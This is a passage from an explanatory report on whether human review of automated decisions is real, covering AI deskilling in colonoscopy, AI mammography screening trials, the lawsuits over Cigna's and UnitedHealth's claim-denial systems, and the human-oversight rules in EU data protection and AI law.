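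The study was observational rather than randomized, so patients who had unaided colonoscopies after AI arrived may have differed from earlier patients in ways that the statistical adjustment missed. Seasonal variation or an existing downward trend could also explain some of the decline. The study covered only three months before the change and three months after, so it can't show whether the decline lasted.

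A Norwegian trial has since found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres. Among the six experienced doctors, the share was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. Among the seven less experienced doctors, it was 31.9% before AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% afterwards. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the less experienced doctors' final share did not differ significantly from their first.

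Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing explains the different results. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The loss might therefore come from a habit of relying on the AI's marks, which fades once the marks are gone. It would still matter if a hospital's software suddenly failed, because the doctors would have to work unaided before the habit had faded.

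The Norwegian result also has limits. The experienced doctors gained nothing from the AI, so they may have relied on it too little to lose any skill. The result excludes growths under 5 millimetres, which are among those that AI most often helps doctors find. The less experienced doctors were still learning during the study, which took some of them about two years, so ordinary progress could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of them performed only 14 to 25 colonoscopies in the last phase.

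Neither study involved radiologists, and MASAI was poorly suited to detect a loss of skill because its radiologists stayed in practice by reading the mammograms randomly assigned to be read without AI. A programme that used AI for every mammogram would end that practice unless it scheduled some sessions without AI, much as Bainbridge proposed for plant operators. Sánchez suggests regular audits of unaided performance, but adds that nobody knows how often they are needed.

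### What the trial left untested

A radiologist read every examination in MASAI, so the trial can show that AI with radiologists did at least as well as two radiologists, but not how much the radiologists added to the AI. That question matters because, at 50 examinations an hour, radiologists spent about 600 hours on the examinations with scores of 1 to 7 and found six cancers, or one for every hundred hours.

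In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish trial, AI alone identified 0.98 times as many cancers as two radiologists (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.04), according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026). But *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026) explains that examinations the AI scored above a threshold went to a consensus conference. Radiologists therefore still ruled on the suspicious cases, and the AI could replace only a person's first look at normal images.

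MASAI used one reading centre, one make of mammography machine and one AI system. Fourteen of its 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience in breast imaging, and the experiments on automation bias suggest that a less experienced team might be more easily misled. The researchers did not record race or ethnicity, so they can't say whether the AI worked equally well for women of different racial and ethnic groups.

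Non-randomised studies elsewhere have mostly found similar benefits. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* (2025) reports that in a German study of 463,094 women, radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women with AI. In Denmark's programme, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 with AI, while false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. In South Korea, where one radiologist reads each mammogram, detection was 13.8% higher with AI. These results make it less likely that MASAI's success was specific to Skåne, but they provide little evidence about interval cancers.

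The software also changes faster than researchers can evaluate it. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (2026) compared MASAI's version of Transpara with a newer one on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. Both versions gave the top score to about 45% of interval cancers, so MASAI's rules would have sent more than half of them to a single reader. Gommers and colleagues published the final results for the older version in January 2026, more than three years after the last woman joined the trial. A programme that installs an update has to decide how many readers should check the mammograms at each score well before it can know how many cancers the new arrangement misses.

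## Doctors who sign insurance denials

In the Swedish screening trial, a radiologist looked at every mammogram before deciding whether to recall the woman. Many US states similarly require a doctor to review a claim before a health insurer denies it on medical grounds. But an insurer can set up its system so that the doctor signs the denial without opening the patient's file. Patients are suing three of the largest insurers, Cigna, UnitedHealth and Humana, over denials that they say were made by software.

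### How an insurer decides whether to pay

An insurer may review care at three points. Before treatment, the patient's doctor may have to ask for approval (prior authorisation). During a long stay in a nursing facility, the insurer may check from time to time that the patient still needs to be there. After treatment, it decides whether to pay the bill. At each point, it has to decide whether the plan covers this kind of care and whether the care is medically necessary, which roughly means that the patient's condition calls for it.

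ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom that investigated Cigna with The Capitol Forum in 2023, describes how insurers usually process a bill. Staff enter the claim into the insurer's system, a nurse screens it, and a medical director, a doctor employed by the insurer, reviews it. Software can take over much of this by rejecting claims with the wrong codes, approving simple ones, comparing the treatment with the diagnosis, or predicting how long a patient will need care.

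Unlike a missing code, which is a clerical matter, medical necessity depends on the patient. Regulators therefore expect the medical director to examine the records, consult the insurer's coverage policy and use her own expertise before she denies a claim as medically unnecessary. Because the insurer usually saves money by denying a claim, the rule is meant to protect the patient by having someone with medical training make the decision, but it works only if she assesses the case.

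### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

In autumn 2021 Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland with persistent bone pain, had a blood test that confirmed the vitamin D deficiency his doctor suspected. Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill because, according to a letter signed by a medical director, the test was not medically necessary.

The refusal came from a system called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. Cigna keeps a list of tests and treatments and the diagnoses it accepts for each. A computer flags claims that don't match, and medical directors sign the denials in batches. According to Cigna documents that ProPublica obtained, its doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in January and February, which would take about 40 hours at that average. A former Cigna doctor said it took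 ten seconds to submit 50 denials.

The system made it worthwhile for Cigna to refuse small claims. Former executives said that an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay for many inexpensive tests. Cigna added a test for nerve damage to the system after its staff estimated in 2014 that it would then deny more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 a claim. An ordinary review would have cost more than that, so the saving depended on denying claims without anyone opening the files.

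Alan Muney, the former pediatrician whose team created the system, defends it as a cheap way to refuse unnecessary or even harmful care, and argues that everyone gains when health care costs less. Cigna would have to hire many more doctors to review each refusal by hand. Spending five minutes on each of the 300,000 denials would have taken about 75 doctors working full time for those two months.

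Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings, and that a denial cannot deprive a patient of care because the review comes after treatment. Hilton's *Cigna asks court to toss lawsuit accusing it of improperly rejecting claims* reports that the company also said the process is "not powered by AI or an algorithm" and resembles reviews that the federal Medicare agency has long used.

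Cigna has a point that PxDx is not AI, since a list of accepted combinations does not learn from data. It is harder to accept that PxDx is not an algorithm, because a computer applies a fixed rule to each claim. Whether a system uses a list or a neural network, a doctor who signs its denials without looking at them will not catch its mistakes.

The comparison with Medicare is weaker. ProPublica reports that Medicare and Medicaid automatically stop wrongly coded claims but do not use that system to reject payment on medical grounds. In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) admits using PxDx to determine whether certain services are medically necessary. If Cigna wanted a fixed rule about vitamin D tests, it could have written one into its plans, where members could read it before having the test, instead of sending them a medical judgement with a doctor's name on it.

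### The nH Predict lawsuits

nH Predict forecasts how long a patient will need to stay in a skilled nursing facility after leaving hospital. It belongs to naviHealth, a company that began reviewing such care for UnitedHealth's plans in July 2019 and that UnitedHealth bought in 2020. Humana used it too. The patients have Medicare Advantage, in which a private insurer provides the benefits of Medicare, the federal health programme mainly for older people.

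Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of the insurance industry. His estate leads the case against the company. The original *Class Action Complaint* (2023) alleges that UnitedHealth used AI in place of medical professionals to override patients' own doctors, knowing that the model had a 90% error rate.

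UnitedHealth denies this. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) says that naviHealth has about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, who can approve care but cannot deny it. Coordinators who can't tell whether care is necessary refer the case to one of about 122 medical directors. The memorandum says that the director examines the patient's clinical information and applies Medicare's criteria without relying on nH Predict, and that the tool helps staff plan for the patient's discharge, for instance by arranging care at home.

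Even if all of that is true, the tool could affect how many patients lose cover. UnitedHealth says that coordinators also use it to help set review dates. If nH Predict forecasts a stay of 17 days, for example, a coordinator might schedule a review for day 16. A doctor may then judge the case honestly from the records, but the forecast has helped determine when she is asked. If she is asked earlier or more often, cover has more chances to end.

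Targets could have a stronger effect. HEALTH CARE un-covered writes that naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 goal of keeping stays within 1% of the forecast, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. For a single 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours, which would leave almost no room for clinical judgement. If the goal applied to an average across patients, coordinators could extend some stays but would have to shorten others.

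The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after hospital stays more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The rise is a good reason to investigate, but it does not show that nH Predict caused it, because UnitedHealth began using naviHealth's staff and procedures at the same time.

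### Where the cases stand

None of the three cases has reached trial. In each, the plaintiffs want to represent a class, meaning everyone the insurer treated the same way, and a judge must approve this.

| | Cigna | UnitedHealth | Humana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | PxDx | nH Predict | nH Predict |
| Main claims that judges allowed in 2025 | Breach of fiduciary duty, unfair competition | Breach of contract and of good faith | Fraud, unjust enrichment, breach of contract and of good faith |
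| Request to represent a class | Made on 30 October 2026 | Due by 31 December 2026 | Due by 15 October 2026 |

The Cigna plaintiffs are seeking a class of 3 million people (Hoff, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*, 2026). Only two of the six named plaintiffs were left by August, when both sides agreed to extend the timetable (*Joint Stipulation*, 2026). Cigna initially said it could not confirm that PxDx had affected the first two people who sued (Medical Economics, 2023). The judge dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits but allowed others to proceed because Cigna's own rules require a doctor to evaluate the need for care (Courthouse News, *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims*, 2025).

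The UnitedHealth case also rests on the insurer's own promise. Federal Medicare law displaced most of the plaintiffs' state-law claims, but the contract claims survived because the court can resolve them by deciding whether UnitedHealth kept its written commitment that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions. The case therefore may not settle whether the patients needed more care.

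In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, whether the company designed it to replace doctors' decisions, and how the company evaluated, paid and disciplined coordinators and medical directors. UnitedHealth does not have to hand over the tool's source code or underlying data, which will make it harder for the plaintiffs to measure the error rate independently.

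The plaintiffs also argue that members overpaid for their insurance because they did not get the review they were promised. In August UnitedHealth asked to add the defence that courts should not second-guess rates filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs object that the request came more than a year late (*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave*, 2026). The case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027 under Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026).

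The plaintiffs suing Humana say it failed to tell members that it used AI in coverage decisions, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Class Action Against Humana Gets Federal Judge's Go-Ahead* (2025). Humana's attempt to have the suit dismissed only partly succeeded, and it filed its answer in September 2025. The US District Court for the Western District of Kentucky's *Order* (2026) gives Humana until 13 January 2027 to respond to the plaintiffs' request to certify a class, and gives the plaintiffs until 13 April to reply.

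### Telling nominal review from real review

Time per case is the easiest measure to collect, but it can only prove that a review was nominal. Nobody can read a medical record in 1.2 seconds, but a doctor who keeps a file open for ten minutes may be reading it or answering email. Averages also hide how much the time varies between cases. A doctor who spent ten minutes on one case in every 500 and no time on the others would still average 1.2 seconds.

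A record of what the doctor opened is more useful than a record of how long she spent on the claim. Two former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that the claims they received for denial lacked even basic information such as the patient's race and gender. A doctor with so little information can't tell that the computer is wrong, however long she looks. UnitedHealth says its medical directors see each patient's clinical information, and computer logs could help confirm whether they opened it before deciding.

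As with the Spanish police officers and their risk tool, a low rate of disagreement is not enough to tell whether doctors are catching errors. Doctors at two insurers may each reverse 10 of 1,000 proposed denials, catching all 10 errors at one insurer but only 10 of 200 at the other. At naviHealth, the rate would also depend on which cases coordinators refer to medical directors, who see only those cases.

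Reversals on appeal can't establish how often denials are wrong, because they cover only the cases that patients appealed. HEALTH CARE un-covered explains that the 90% error rate in the UnitedHealth suit is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and that the complaint also says only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Of 100,000 denials, then, patients would have appealed 200 and won 180. Those appeals don't show whether the other 99,800 denials were right, so even if every appeal was decided correctly, the true error rate could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%.

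People who appeal are not a random sample of those denied coverage. They may have stronger cases than those who give up, or more help from relatives and doctors. Some win because they send records the insurer had not seen, so the first reviewer may have judged correctly on what she had. Some people with strong cases never appeal because they are too ill or the bill is small.

The 0.2% may not apply to these patients. PBS gives the same share for 49 million denials by health insurers in 2021, but HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that patients appealed about 12% of the 3.2 million prior authorisation requests that Medicare Advantage plans denied in 2023. Insurers reversed more than 80% of the denials that patients appealed. The higher appeal rate makes these figures more informative. Insurers reversed at least 9.6% of all the denials, or about 300,000, and if patients had appealed every denial,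 the share reversed could still have been as high as about 98%.

High reversal rates are also weak evidence about nH Predict in particular. Federal investigators found that about 95% of appealed denials of skilled-nursing stays ended in approval, compared with 97% of those that naviHealth had processed. Because the rates are so close, any problem probably extends well beyond one company's tool.

A low reversal rate can also mislead if the insurer decides appeals itself. When van Terheyden appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, though he could hardly have documented one without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid for it.

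Incentives help explain why a reviewer might not open a patient's file. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases they had cleared, and a doctor who opened files would have fallen behind. Cigna also expected only 5% of patients to appeal. At that rate, even if every appeal succeeded, it would keep 95% of the savings from wrongly refused tests, before counting the cost of handling the appeals.

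The best measure would be to have independent doctors review a random sample of denials, whether or not the patient appealed. They would see the full record but not the first decision. With 400 cases and an error rate near 10%, they could estimate the rate to within about three percentage points. An insurer could also plant some wrong denials in the queue, as airports do with fictional threats, and count how many its medical directors stop.

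### Laws that require a clinician to decide

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may make that judgement. The clinician must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. Software used in the review must not base its result solely on data about a group of patients. The state's Department of Managed Health Care and Department of Insurance supervise insurers and can inspect the software.

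SB 1120 clearly rules out the practice that former Cigna doctors describe, because a doctor who signed 50 denials in ten seconds could not have considered 50 patients' histories. But California already required insurers to conduct a "thorough, fair and objective investigation" of claims, and a former state insurance commissioner told ProPublica that he could hardly imagine a review lasting seconds meeting that standard. SB 1120 makes the clinician's duty more explicit but sets no minimum time per case, and a regulator still needs the logs to check whether a doctor has complied.

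Other states word their laws differently. Since January 2026, Nebraska has barred insurers from using AI as the sole basis for a denial on medical grounds. An insurer could argue that a doctor's click meets that standard. Texas went further in September 2025 by prohibiting automated systems from making such a decision even in part, and its insurance commissioner can audit how insurers use them. Arizona's law, which took effect in July 2026, requires a medical director to review each denial individually, exercise independent medical judgement and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. This law comes closest of the three to defining real review, though independent judgement is also the hardest thing for an inspector to verify.

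State laws leave large gaps because they generally don't cover health plans that employers fund themselves, which come under federal law. They also don't usually govern Medicare Advantage, which is why the court dismissed most of the claims in the lawsuit against UnitedHealth.

The federal Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) sets the rules for Medicare Advantage and audits the plans. Since 2024 it has required plans to decide medical necessity from the individual patient's circumstances. A physician or other appropriate professional with relevant expertise must review any denial based on medical necessity before the plan issues it. CMS has also told insurers that a predicted length of stay cannot by itself justify ending a patient's care in a nursing facility. UnitedHealth says that nH Predict informs planning and that a doctor decides, an account that closely fits those rules.

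UnitedHealth says that its coordinators stopped using nH Predict for prior authorisation in May 2023, a month after CMS published the rules, which is the one hint that the rules had an effect. However, the coordinators still use it during nursing-facility stays, and the company does not say why it made the change. The lawsuits can't show whether the newer laws work, because the denials that UnitedHealth's plaintiffs dispute date from 2022 to March 2024 and ProPublica's figures for Cigna come from 2022. It is unclear whether doctors at any of the three insurers now spend longer on a denial or overturn more of the wrong ones.

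## European law on human oversight

The state laws on insurance denials cover one kind of decision, while two European Union laws rely on human review for many, including decisions about lending, hiring and public benefits. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, limits when important decisions about people can be fully automated. The AI Act of 2024 requires companies to build and use certain AI systems so that people can oversee them.

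### Decisions without a person

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. The regulation's preamble gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. A program that recommends films falls outside the rule because so little depends on it.

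A lender may automate the decision under any of three exceptions: the automation is necessary for a contract with the applicant, EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or the applicant explicitly consents. When the lender relies on the contract or on consent, it must let the applicant obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. Tighter limits apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

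This kind of human intervention comes after the decision and only if the applicant asks for it. Like an insurance appeal, it therefore misses people who don't complain. But the reviewer has fewer cases to examine and hears from the applicant, who may have information the program lacked, for instance that the unpaid bill on her record belongs to another person with the same name.

Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, a company cannot avoid the article by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. If an employee routinely applies the program's result without influencing it, the decision still counts as solely automated.

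### The SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet judgments

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that scores people on how likely they are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. After a lender refused someone a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA for the data behind the score. The agency disclosed the score and outlined its method, but said the weight it gave each factor was a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that the lenders made the decisions.

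The Court of Justice of the EU rejected that argument in December 2023, in case C-634/21. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost every case. The judges also read Article 22 as a prohibition, which applies whether or not the applicant objects.

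The judges wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the lender's step counted as a decision, the applicant could ask the lender for an explanation, but the lender had not calculated the score and couldn't explain it. SCHUFA could explain the score but would not have to.

An employee's signature on the refusal therefore doesn't settle whether Article 22 applies. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, interpret the judgment to mean that a decision can count as automated if the score was decisive, even if the person responsible has real power to decide otherwise. The Court did not specify how much influence is too much. A high rate of agreement with the score would not show whether a bank's staff defer to it, as with the Spanish police officers and their risk tool.

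In case C-203/22, decided in February 2025, a mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check by the agency Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that she was entitled to learn the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because she could not understand either. It might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much she may see.

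An explanation makes the right to contest a decision much more useful. If the agency tells the customer that she would have passed with one fewer missed payment, she and a human reviewer can check whether she missed them all. But this kind of explanation exposes wrong data better than it exposes a bad rule. It could show that her postcode lowered her score without showing whether people in that postcode are less likely to pay.

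### The proposal to change Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) reproduces the proposed wording. Article 22 would list the cases in which a decision "may be based solely on automated processing", instead of giving people a right not to be subject to automated decisions. The three exceptions would stay, but the contract exception would apply "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means".

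AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), from the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objects that the Commission wants to move away from a general ban on automated decisions. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, makes a similar criticism. The new wording matters less than they suggest. A company could still automate a decision "only" in the three listed cases, and the Court already treats the present wording as a prohibition with exceptions.

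The added clause about contracts would change more. At present, a lender that could easily have an employee assess applications would struggle to argue that full automation is necessary. Under the proposal, the option of using an employee would no longer count against full automation. The Commission did not propose to change the paragraph that gives applicants the right to human intervention, so they could still ask for a person afterwards. In practice, human review would move from before the decision to after it, and only for applicants who request it.

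The change to Article 22 may not survive. Early in 2026, the Council, through which the governments of the member states negotiate, appeared to drop it in its first compromise text, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October, according to its *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Society for Computers & Law's summary of that position, *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*, lists amendments on research, sensitive data and data breaches but none on automated decisions. This is consistent with the Council having dropped the change, though the summary may be incomplete. The European Parliament must still agree its own position before it can negotiate with the Council, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. The present Article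 22 applies until the two adopt a new law.

### What the AI Act requires of designers

The AI Act regulates AI systems rather than decisions, so its duties apply even when a person makes every decision. Its human oversight duties cover high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. The first is systems for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring, education, public benefits and policing. The second is AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as lifts and toys. Laux and Ruschemeier cite a Commission estimate that 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

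The list does not include general-purpose coding agents. It does include the safety of critical infrastructure, but the Act's preamble excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity from that category. Companies that use AI to write code or contain intruders will therefore mostly have to decide for themselves how much human review they need.

Article 14 applies to the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name. The provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, including by giving it suitable interface tools. This oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in normal use and in foreseeable misuse. The measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting where people use it. The provider may build some measures into the system and specify others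 for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to carry out.

The provider must also enable the people who oversee the system to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate". The table takes these from the European Commission's *Article 14*, which reproduces the legal text, and adds an example of how each might apply to software that ranks job applicants.

| What the overseer must be able to do | Example for a hiring tool |
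|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions | Know that it was tested on office jobs, and see that it has started rejecting every nurse |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Record her own view of some applicants before seeing their ranks |
| Interpret the output correctly | Know that a score of 80 is a rank, not an 80% chance of doing the job well |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Interview someone whom it ranked last |
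| Intervene or stop the system safely | Halt the ranking without losing applications |

None of the five duties requires a person to approve each output, so a provider could comply with a human on the loop. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a list, where the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. This is stricter than the double reading in Skåne, where the second radiologist can see what the first concluded. But the two-person rule does not apply to police, migration, border or asylum authorities if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. A false match by one of these authorities could lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

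### What the AI Act requires of users

Article 26 sets the duties of deployers. An employer that buys the hiring tool must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It must monitor how the tool performs, suspend use of the tool if it presents a risk, and report serious incidents. It must ensure that any input data it controls are relevant and representative, and keep the tool's automatic logs for at least six months. It must tell workers before it uses a high-risk system in the workplace, and tell applicants that the system helps make decisions about them. Fines for breaching these duties or the provider's can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

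These duties directly cover two of the conditions for real review, competence and authority. Article 26 does not mention time, although a regulator could reasonably treat it as part of "the necessary support". It also does not mention independent information or protect employees who often disagree with the system. It leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when they carry out the provider's oversight measures. An employer could therefore appoint a well-trained recruiter with full authority to override the tool, then give her 400 applications per eight-hour day, which leaves 72 seconds for each.

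The Robodebt staff and the medical directors at Cigna had formal authority too, but performance measures rewarded them for working quickly. A regulator checking whether oversight was real would have to examine workloads and targets as well as training certificates.

### Later deadlines and missing standards

The high-risk duties were due to apply to most systems from August 2026, but a separate part of the Omnibus postponed them. The EU adopted the Omnibus on 29 June 2026, and it took effect in late July. Duties for the uses listed in Annex III now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028. The Commission's consolidated text marks no amendment to Article 14, so companies have more time to meet the same oversight requirements.

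The delay was partly due to late technical standards and official guidance, according to Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*. In 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for the Act, and they put human oversight in the same planned standard as logging and transparency. Companies don't have to follow the standards, but once the EU has formally recognised one, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. A standard could therefore set specific tests for whether a system is "effectively overseen".

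Article 14 names five abilities that a provider can design for, but it doesn't specify how many errors an overseer should catch, how many cases one overseer can handle or what evidence would show that the oversight works. In a November 2026 opinion column, *AI's human in the loop means you*, McClune (2026) overstated the problem by complaining that nobody had yet told companies exactly how to carry out the oversight duty or how authorities will enforce it. A company that chooses its software and staffing before the standard is final may have to change them later.

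### Whether authorities can enforce awareness

Laux and Ruschemeier believe that Article 14 of the AI Act is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, automation bias. They find it odd that the Act mentions no other bias, although overseers are prone to others, and that it only requires providers to enable people to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that authorities can enforce this duty.

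Awareness of automation bias is a state of mind. Courts infer states of mind, such as whether a defendant intended a crime, but a single decision rarely shows whether automation bias affected it. A recruiter who accepts a bad ranking may have trusted the tool too much, or she may have read the application carefully and made the same mistake. Showing a bias normally takes many decisions, preferably from an experiment, which would be expensive to set up after something has gone wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on psychologists instead. A psychologist could examine what the deployer told its overseers about the bias, or check the times of their decisions for signs of inattention.

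It may also be unclear what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example in which a provider considers its hiring tool fair if the selection rate for each group is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. If the tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the tool fails the provider's test. The employer may still consider the process fair, and European discrimination law may not use the same threshold. If these standards conflict, it is hard to prove that an overseer who accepted the result was biased towards the machine.

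Laux and Ruschemeier also argue that the Act assigns responsibility poorly. Research links automation bias to interface design, tiredness, workload, training, task complexity and whether people are accountable for the outcome. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, but the deployer controls most of the other factors, and Article 26 doesn't mention automation bias. They think courts should read Articles 14 and 26 together and require deployers to address the bias as far as they can. Otherwise, they worry, providers will add a warning to the manual and do nothing more.

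The Act's design duties provide a partial answer. Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", and enabling awareness is one of several means to that end. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a measure which fails to make people aware does not satisfy the article. An authority could go further and test the results of oversight, so that it would not have to prove anyone's state of mind.

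Bono's phishing trial shows how such a test could work. Bono compared analysts who saw the agent's wrong all-clear with analysts who worked without AI, and the difference suggests that the agent misled some analysts, although nobody could tell which ones. A provider could run a similar comparison before selling a hiring tool, by planting wrong rankings and counting how many recruiters still choose the right candidates with and without the tool's advice. If recruiters did much worse with the advice, the provider could change the interface.

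The design duties can also cover working conditions, because Article 14 lets the provider specify measures for the deployer to take. For example, a provider that tested its tool with recruiters handling 60 applications a day could set that number as a limit in the instructions, which the deployer would have to follow. Providers have a commercial reason not to do this, since a tool that needs more staff is harder to sell. The Act therefore lets providers address working conditions but doesn't require them to, so Laux and Ruschemeier's criticism is stronger on this point than on design.

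They propose that the technical standards refer to current research on automation bias. They regard testing each oversight arrangement by experiment as a possible "gold standard", but expect lawmakers to find it too costly for every high-risk system. A cheaper alternative would be a checklist of known causes and remedies, verified by psychologists. It would be easier to inspect, but a company could complete it without finding out whether its reviewers catch errors. It would make sense to require experiments for widely sold tools, where one test could serve many deployers, and accept checklists for the rest.

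Efforts to reduce automation bias can also go too far. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that a provider might encourage overseers to reject the system's output too readily, because the Act warns against trusting it too much but not against trusting it too little. They suggest that lawmakers may have chosen to tolerate human error to keep decisions in human hands. But when a recruiter wrongly rejects an applicant whom the tool ranked first, the applicant is harmed as much as if the tool had made the mistake. A useful test would therefore count wrong overrides as well as missed errors.

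### Discriminatory advice in hiring and lending

In an experiment published in 2025, the European Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre, tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination. Professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either an AI system designed to be fair or one that discriminated. They were about as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination.

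Participants' own biases also affected the results. Those who worked with the fair system made less gender-biased choices, but their prejudices still had some influence because they could override fair advice as easily as unfair advice. In interviews, professionals put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to override a recommendation.

This is a poor result under the break-even rule for human review. If reviewers reject right and wrong recommendations equally often, review reduces errors only when more than half of the recommendations are wrong. The comparison is rough because even a discriminatory system gives many applicants the same advice a fair one would. The participants' choices also didn't affect anyone's job or loan, and real recruiters may take more care. Still, Article 14 relies on overseers to reduce risks to fundamental rights, and the overseers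 in this experiment did little to reduce discrimination, one of the best-known of those risks.

One likely reason is that discrimination is hard to see in a single case. In Laux and Ruschemeier's example, the tool might select three of ten women and four of ten men, a difference that could easily be chance. If it selected 300 of 1,000 women and 400 of 1,000 men, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. A recruiter who judges applicants one at a time doesn't see these rates, but someone who examined six months of logs could. For this risk, the deployer's duties to monitor the system and keep its logs may therefore protect applicants better than the recruiter's power to override the tool.

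### The incentive to add a nominal reviewer

A rule that applies only to "solely" automated decisions gives companies a reason to add a person, whether or not that person does anything. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, describe the wider habit of using the phrase "human in the loop" to make an AI system sound safe without explaining what the human does. They named it after greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how well they treat the environment.

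Wilson and colleagues' clearest example of a legal incentive to claim human involvement is the AI Liability Directive, a proposed EU law that the Commission has since withdrawn. It would have excluded systems in which a human played a role. They see a similar problem in the GDPR, but overstate it when they write that the right of access applies only to solely automated decisions. Anyone can ask a company for a copy of their personal data, though the additional right to information about the logic of a decision is tied to automated decision-making.

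A bank can spend less on staff by pretending that people make its automated decisions than by admitting that the decisions are automated. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bank's program refuses 10,000 loans a month. If the bank admits that the decisions are fully automated and 5% of applicants ask for human intervention, it must review 500 cases. At 20 minutes each, that takes about 167 hours. If it instead pays an employee to click "confirm" on all 10,000 refusals at five seconds each, that takes about 14 hours, and the bank can claim that Article 22 doesn't apply. The applicants would then lose the only careful review on offer.

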